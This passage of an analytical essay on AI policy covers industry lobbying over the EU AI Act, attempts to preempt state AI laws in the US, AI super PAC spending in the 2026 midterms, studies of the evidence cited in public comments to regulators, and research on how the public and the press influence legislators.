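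The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 included binding rules on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for and reduce serious dangers and report incidents. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Many open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. An EU interviewee named the open-source exemption and the computing threshold as points where companies had pushed to narrow the law.

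The developers therefore failed to keep their models out of the law but had some success in limiting its requirements. Neither result is easy to attribute to money. Companies accounted for most of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, yet they lost the main argument that year. ChatGPT did more than any lobby to bring the models under the law, and the most effective opposition came from three governments, which could vote on the law.

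Companies have also pushed for delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. One of Wei's interviewees had suggested in early 2024 that some companies might be slowing the standards bodies deliberately, but this was one person's suggestion, and writing standards is slow anyway.

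The duties on general-purpose models had already begun on schedule in August 2025. The proposed delay concerned hiring, credit, policing and other uses where researchers have documented present harms. It would also benefit many companies unconnected to frontier models, including European manufacturers, so the lobby for it was broader than the lobby over the model duties.

### Preemption in the United States

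American companies have sought a federal statute that would bar states from regulating AI and leave the subject to Congress. Congress seldom passes AI bills, so a company that wants few rules would gain nearly as much from such a statute as from persuading every state not to regulate.

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

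The 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate the opposition to it. Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, so the vote is better evidence that a bargain failed than that 99 senators opposed the ban. The failure still matters, because the White House and the largest AI companies were on the losing side. The winners were state officials, child-safety groups and the music business, which together had influence in nearly every Republican senator's state.

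Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

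An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but its threat of lawsuits and lost funding may persuade legislators not to pass one. Any such effect was limited. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. A count of new laws would not show which bills legislators softened or never introduced because of the order.

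In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws, and Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

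By August the same two members had introduced the FRONTIER Act. The table compares it with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What companies would owe in return |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development for three years | Some federal oversight, too little for safety groups |
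| FRONTIER Act, by August 2026 | New transparency rules on catastrophic risks | Published safety plans and independent audits |

Opponents of preemption could not pass federal AI rules of their own, but they have made its supporters offer more and ask for less with each attempt to remove the states' rules. Preemption limited to "AI development" would seem to leave in place state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, which concern present harms more than catastrophic ones.

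By the end of November 2026, the companies seeking preemption had failed to get it from Congress in the tax bill, the defence bill and the separate bills of 2026. Their one success is the executive order, which is also the step easiest to attribute to money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI companies joining many other corporate donors to Trump's inauguration and argues that the donations brought clear policy benefits. The timing is consistent with that, but Trump also wanted to beat China and distrusted regulation, and might have signed the same order without a donation. The defeats in Congress are stronger evidence about money's influence, because the companies spent heavily and lost.

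### The case for one national rule, and the reply

Companies argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow AI development and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The Trump administration also argues that the industry is a national security priority, so no state should be able to hold it back, according to the California television station KION.

The practical part of the argument is sound. A developer offers much the same model in every state, so if states have different rules on testing or disclosure, it must either meet the strictest everywhere or maintain several versions. Start-ups, unlike Google, can't afford lawyers in every state capital. The present arrangement also raises a democratic objection, because a strict Californian law can in effect set the rules for people in Ohio who never voted for it.

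The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's position that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws. An executive order only instructs the federal government, and an agency can override state law only where Congress has given it the power. If EPIC is right, the order's legal force depends on which lawsuits the Justice Department can win under existing statutes.

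This reply does not address what Congress should do. On that question, opponents of preemption mainly argue that having a national rule is different from having no rules at all. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic said in February 2026 it was funding a group opposed to federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". That position is compatible with preemption as long as Congress replaces the state laws with strong enough safeguards.

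The TAKE IT DOWN Act supports the opponents' case, because Congress passed it after years of state laws on intimate images. A ten-year ban on state laws in a new field would leave Congress without such precedents and without the chance to learn from the states' mistakes. Dickinson's warning about regulatory capture is also a problem for the companies. It is an argument for fewer AI laws of any kind, but a single federal rule negotiated with the largest developers is the kind of rule Dickinson expects incumbents to write.

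Whether preempting state AI laws moves issues to Congress or keeps them off the agenda depends largely on whether Congress would then act. Companies that say they want a national standard would be more convincing to doubters if they accepted preemption that took effect only when federal duties did.

### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Companies that fail to get a law through one Congress can try to influence who is elected to the next. The largest AI super PAC network in the 2026 elections, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest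 donors. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and WYSU report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The company's gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, told WYSU that the contest between the networks mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

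Published totals vary because they measure different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, by September 2026 (Campaign Legal Center) |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats (White's tracker, in Stan) |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries (Sledge) |
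| More than $20 million | AI companies' money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google, by August 2026 |

The last figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, as reported in Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That money may buy more influence per dollar than the rest, because state races are cheap and state legislators have written most American AI law.

Pro-industry groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to filings in late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Leading the Future had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*).

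### What the advertisements were about

Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. One of Leading the Future's first ads supported Chris Gober, a lawyer running for Congress in Texas, and called him a "Trump conservative". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Gober was one of at least seven Texas candidates who together received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs. The groups had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, both part of Public First.

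The exceptions were mostly on the side that wants more regulation. In February Public First's nonprofit praised Blackburn in Tennessee for bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. Defending Our Values supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In Kansas a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

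An advertisement about immigration or loyalty to Trump can't put an AI risk on voters' agenda or take one off, but it may still affect politicians, who know who paid for it. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views. One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat can work before any money is spent. A legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid a well-funded opponent produces the kind of nondecision that Bachrach and Baratz described.

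### How the candidates fared

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most capable AI models. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The campaigns did discuss AI in this race. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

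Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a win, but the side with nearly twice as much money lost, and the district chose another supporter of AI safety. The attacks may have caused his defeat, but they did not get rid of the issue, and a dispute over $23 million of outside money probably made more voters aware of it.

Both networks had excellent records in the other primaries. Of Leading the Future's 28 candidates, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to a news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are less impressive than they look, because a group can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the results for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for the AI ones. Fairshake's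 spokesman reported a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 per cent).

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated that, less than a week before the vote, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems nobody had asked for. One explanation for the focus on safe seats is caution about the public mood. Another is that a donor who backs a safe incumbent can be nearly sure of having a grateful member of Congress afterwards.

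AI money did go into some close races. The table lists those decided by the morning after the vote, based on White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It leaves out races where only cryptocurrency groups spent.

| Race | Group and spending | Position | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network, about $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
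| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
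| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |

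The groups lost seven of these ten bets. Leading the Future lost both of its bets, while Public First and the Guardrails Alliance, which both want stronger regulation, won three of four. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and predicting that every Republican would lose gives the right result in nine of the ten cases, all except Ricketts. So these results don't show that voters rewarded the groups that favour regulation.

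South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate. Stan puts the Leading the Future network's spending there at $4.8 million, more than White does, but by either figure it was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. Still, it was a very good year for Democrats, so Andrews may have won for many reasons, and we can't know whether she would have won without the nickname.

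Seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre near them, and that opinion reached the ballot and won, even though the industry was spending more on politics than ever before. This counts against Campaign Legal Center's argument that the industry's money drowns out ordinary voters. The argument is more persuasive for issues voters can't see, such as how a company tests its models, where few people would notice if a legislator dropped a bill.

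In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

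## Who supplies the evidence that officials read?

Most officials can't judge a company's tests of its AI models without help. They get some of the facts they rely on from lobbyists and witnesses at hearings, and others from written comments to federal agencies. Most of these comments are public, so researchers can check who cited what.

### Notice-and-comment and requests for information

Congress often passes broad statutes and leaves agencies to write the detailed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite anyone to comment, and consider the comments before issuing the final version, a procedure called notice-and-comment. Agencies also issue requests for information, which ask the public questions and need not lead to a rule. The public file for a proposed rule or a request for information is called a docket.

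Researchers disagree about how much public comments change rules. Early studies found little sign that businesses had special influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In 2026 Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court.

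The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what goes into a rulemaking, so participants have reason to send too much. A company with many experts can submit more technical material than agency staff or smaller groups can check. Only the best-informed insiders can then follow the agency's decisions (Wagner 2011). This influence through the volume of information is called information capture, and unlike other forms of regulatory capture, it requires no donation, job offer or private meeting.

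It is unclear whether AI companies overwhelm officials with information. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed spoke far more often of companies withholding it.

### What 2,664 comments on AI cited

The most detailed test so far is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026). They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish notices, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". The search returned 208 results, from which they kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to an official response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments.

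They then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments seldom contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. Unreadable files and near-identical letters accounted for most of the remaining cuts. In one pair of letters, a skilled artist and a small business owner made the same complaint about AI and copyright in almost the same words. This left 2,664 comments.

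The result is a sample of professional commenters. Individuals often submit most of the responses to a request for comment, as they did in 2024 when a Commerce Department agency asked about AI models that anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments, 241 from individuals and 30 from firms.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find citations in links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its results against 4,813 passages that people had marked by hand. About 82 per cent of the sentences it identified as containing citations did contain them, and it found about 90 per cent of all such sentences. The researchers then sorted the sources into four kinds using simple rules, a second model and manual checks. Of 26,540 citations, 14,403 were to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government documents and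 1,678 to laws and court cases.

Longer comments cite more, so Tran and colleagues used a regression that separates the effect of length from the effect of who is writing. It also allows for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. Its main result can be written as:

expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.261

A business comment of typical length has about four citations, while a civil society organisation's comment of the same length has about nine, or 2.32 times as many. Doubling the length of any comment multiplies its expected citations by 2.4.

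| Commenter | Citations at typical length | All citations, relative to business | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84 |
| Trade association | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
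| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The differences among the top four groups' totals could be due to chance, but each of the four clearly cites more than businesses do. Trade associations complicate the comparison because many represent the same businesses. They cite laws and government documents far more often than their members do, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a division of labour. Comparing only firms with everyone else therefore underestimates how much evidence industry supplies.

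Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9 per cent of the citations to research. About 43.5 per cent of the preprints cited have since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. No type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another, after adjustment for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A rule telling agencies to disregard unreviewed work would therefore remove a good deal of every group's evidence, often including the newest, because the field moves so fast.

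The researchers also counted self-citations, where an organisation cites its own website or a paper with an author on its staff. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but the top 5 per cent, 38 commenters, made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

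### Whether the comments show information capture

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone allow industry to capture regulators. Companies cited less technical literature than other groups did, which suggests they weren't overwhelming agencies with it, and they were no more likely to cite themselves. The researchers think any risk of capture lies with the few organisations, in any sector, that keep submitting their own work.

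This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but weaker evidence against Wagner's own, which concerns the total amount of material. The researchers held length constant, so they measured how densely each group cites, not how much it writes. By their formula, a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. Length may matter to agencies too. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on rules, found that a comment's length, its topic and the agency receiving it were important signals of whether the agency would take it up.

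Citation counts also miss uncited evidence, such as a company's description of its own unpublished tests, which nobody outside the company can check. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which companies are often best placed to provide.

The researchers also could not judge the quality of sources. More than half of the citations were to websites, which might be technical reports or company blog posts, and the study did not record whether commenters cited a source to support a claim or dispute it. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen officials' choices, because they cite every kind of source. But an advocate can cite court cases, papers and news articles that all support a single demand, and the study did not record what each commenter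 wanted.

Most importantly, many of the dockets never led to a rule, so there was often no final text to check for influence. The study also didn't cover lobbying, hearings or private briefings. A company that has already explained its views to an agency's leaders may see little reason to write a well-sourced comment.

### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

The most popular of these exercises was the Trump administration's request in February 2025 for comments on its AI Action Plan, which it published on 23 July. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort all 10,068. The model discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam". It gave most of the others two of six worldview labels. The labels included accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation;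 safety advocates, who worry most about catastrophic risks; and public interest advocates, who stress rights and fair treatment.

After sorting, there were 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group is too broad to be very useful because it includes private citizens, universities, the US Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase, so the close reading is more informative.

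Companies agreed that the United States should lead in AI and mostly wanted light regulation, but they disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed. Microsoft and IBM argued that customers would not adopt AI without trust, and favoured voluntary standards. Anthropic was the main company to press for safety measures, including compulsory tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks. Industry submissions rarely mentioned discrimination, which was central to the submission from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

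Carvão and colleagues finished their work before the plan came out, so they could not compare the requests with it. An analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made that comparison for about 755 comments from organisations. The table combines the two analyses.

| Request | Some of those who made it | The plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon, Google | Included |
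| More power and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic | Included, with faster permits and looser environmental rules |
| Support for open models | IBM, Meta | Included |
| Tighter export controls | Anthropic | Included, and given more weight than in most comments |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | Partly: agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
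| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic | No requirement, but support for evaluations |
| Bias audits and remedies for people harmed | Leadership Conference | Left out |
| Protection of copyright | Nearly all the individuals | Left out |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Left out |

IAPP lists the measure on state laws, a condition on funding, among the administration's own ideas. But several of the largest companies had asked for federal preemption, and the condition is about as close to that as the White House could get without Congress. The plan also included priorities that few commenters had raised, such as stopping "woke AI".

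Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, also compared the comments with the plan, but used software that groups words that occur together. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' concerns about the effect of AI on their lives appeared less.

The match between the plan and industry's requests doesn't prove that the comments shaped the plan. Trump's order of January 2025 had already made American "dominance" in AI the policy and asked for a plan to achieve it. Companies wrote with that goal in mind, so their requests fitted the plan before officials read them, while people who wanted less AI were asking for something the order hadn't invited. Some omissions also have ordinary explanations. A privacy law, for example, needs Congress, and the plan contained no legislative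 proposals.

The treatment of copyright is better evidence of whose comments counted. Copyright was a leading concern of more than 9,000 individuals. The plan does not mention it, though Trump said in a speech launching the plan that enforcement should not hold back innovation. The number of people who raised an issue seems to have mattered little. Aaronson and Moreno reached a similar conclusion about consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, where they found no real dialogue between officials and the few people who responded.

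### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

People on several sides of AI policy say they want it to rest on evidence, but they disagree about what officials should do when there is little. The argument intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

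The case for waiting to regulate AI rests on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand this marginal risk. He says earlier fears came to little. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models followed with little effect on security threats, and deepfakes did not visibly change the 2024 presidential election. In a more moderate argument that year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by seventeen academics, proposed that governments require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

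Casado was open about his interest. Fortune (2024) reported that he told an audience that as an investor he should be a voice but "should not drive the conversation", and that he had been driving it on SB 1047. He hoped academics would take over.

The main reply is that the academics' evidence has its own biases. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies publish selectively, that researchers study what is easy to measure, and that a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. They also point out that five of the seventeen academics, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article said that some authors had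 unlisted affiliations, but did not list them.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. They compare Lofgren's letter with 1965 testimony on smoking and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the wording is very similar. The similarity is a reason for caution but does not prove bad faith, since honest scientists also say that evidence is uncertain. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry's calls for evidence may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite so little evidence themselves. But their data do not show whether the businesses that cite little are the ones making those calls.

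The demand for evidence can also hold back action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology and geopolitics, made this demand when he opposed rules on AI discrimination, calling them "a solution in search of a problem".

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had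 fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

Opponents say that paperwork is a burden too. In its comment on the Action Plan, the investment firm True Ventures called compulsory algorithm assessments a "gut punch to startups". Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that the duties would apply to the most advanced systems. They treat the cost as very small but do not estimate it. Another objection is that reports would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

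This narrows the disagreement. The seventeen academics also favoured incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should require. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, has since argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that AI policy lacks any body that can establish what scientists agree on, and proposed giving the job to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. The conference would borrow methods from the UN's climate panel, whose experts argue until they agree, or else state their uncertainty on a fixed scale and record dissent. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. Such a body could tell officials how far to trust a preprint, but it could assess only what companies had let researchers see.

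Events since then, above all the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, have weakened Casado's claim that the risks are mostly hypothetical. Officials would not have learned of those incidents from citations in public comments, but they might have if the law had required the companies to report them.

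## How do researchers, advocates and the public get a risk onto the agenda?

Most people who worry about AI don't employ a lobbyist or comment on federal dockets, but they can still reach officials through advocacy groups, the press, elections and emails. Researchers have tested a few of these routes directly, and events in 2026 provide evidence about several more.

### Emails to state legislators

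Schiff and Schiff, who run a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, tested the simplest route, contacting legislators directly, in a field experiment in late 2021. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, to invite them to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The others added either a story or expert information with a fact sheet, and stressed either economic and geopolitical stakes or social and ethical ones. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

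Because Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random, differences in the responses should come from the emails and not from the legislators. They counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged 30 per cent more than the control group. Expert information did about as well as stories. Ethical and economic versions of the emails also did equally well, among legislators of both parties.

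The equal results surprised Schiff and Schiff, because government reports on AI usually call for more technical expertise, and much official writing treats AI mainly as a source of innovation. The results are encouraging for an advocacy group with a good case and no engineers, but the effect is modest. If 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the plain email, a 30 per cent increase would mean 13 in 100. A click is a weak sign of attention, and an aide may have made it. The emails also did not ask anyone to support a rule. In the survey of state legislators from the same period, the parties agreed that AI's ethical risks deserved attention but disagreed over remedies, so Republicans may have been willing to read about an ethical problem that they would not have voted to regulate.

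Legislators in states without an AI law engaged significantly more than others, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year. Their members probably have the fewest other sources of information, and they were the hardest to reach.

### Does Congress follow the public?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether public attention to AI comes before attention in Congress. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, are 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to label each item as about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, and an item could have more than one label.

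Schiff then compared the weekly totals using ARIMA, a method that accounts for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. Without that correction, two unrelated series that both grew over three years would look connected. The table shows how much more members of Congress tweeted about AI in a week when activity by the public or the newspaper was one standard deviation above normal.

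| Subject | Public more active | *New York Times* more active |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Innovation and the economy | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics | +13.1% (may be chance) | +13.6% (may be chance) |
| Competition with other countries | +3.7% (may be chance) | +3.7% (may be chance) |

The influence ran mostly from the public to Congress. When members of Congress tweeted more about AI, the public tweeted only 2.4 per cent more. A second method, which tracks effects into later weeks, gave the same pattern.

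Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special role on ethics. The first claim is fairly well supported. The second is less certain, because the estimate for ethics is smaller but not zero, and the difference between 13 and 20 per cent could be chance. The trend in each group's tweets is better evidence for it. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in AI ethics elsewhere, perhaps from academics, civil rights groups or the press.

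People who put #AI in their tweets are not a representative sample of the public. Many of them probably work in technology or invest in it, which would explain their interest in innovation. Congress's tweet counts are also small. Schiff gives its normal rate as 6.66 AI tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years come to about 9.5 a week, which would put the main effect nearer 16 per cent than 22. The results also conflict with a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities across 100 topics. All the data come from before ChatGPT, when far fewer voters had an opinion about AI.

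### Which risks the news covers

The newspaper column in the table suggests that the press has some influence on Congress, so it matters which AI risks journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven groups.

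In the United States, 37 per cent of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, such as inequality, and 31 per cent covered malicious use. Discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI safety each appeared in about 20 per cent. Harm from the way people use AI, including unsafe reliance on it, was the least-covered group, at 9 per cent across all six countries.

Right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36 per cent of their articles, compared with 25 per cent for left-leaning outlets, but the two groups focused on different problems. Right-leaning outlets reported that ChatGPT might favour the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition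 match. Legislators in the two parties may therefore be reading about different kinds of AI bias. This may be how "woke AI" got into the AI Action Plan of 2025 when so few commenters had asked for it.

However, only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 per cent of the articles they found, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. They measured press coverage, not whether officials noticed it.

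### Chatbots and children

The amount of press coverage is a poor guide to which bills follow. Harm to chatbot users falls largely in the group of risks that the press covered least, yet by August 2026 it was the main subject of 13 entries in Steptoe's tracker, more than any other subject.

A few individual cases probably explain this. In October 2024, the last month of the news sample, reporters covered the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. In August 2025 they covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Both families blamed chatbots and sued. In September 2025, Setzer's mother and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley.

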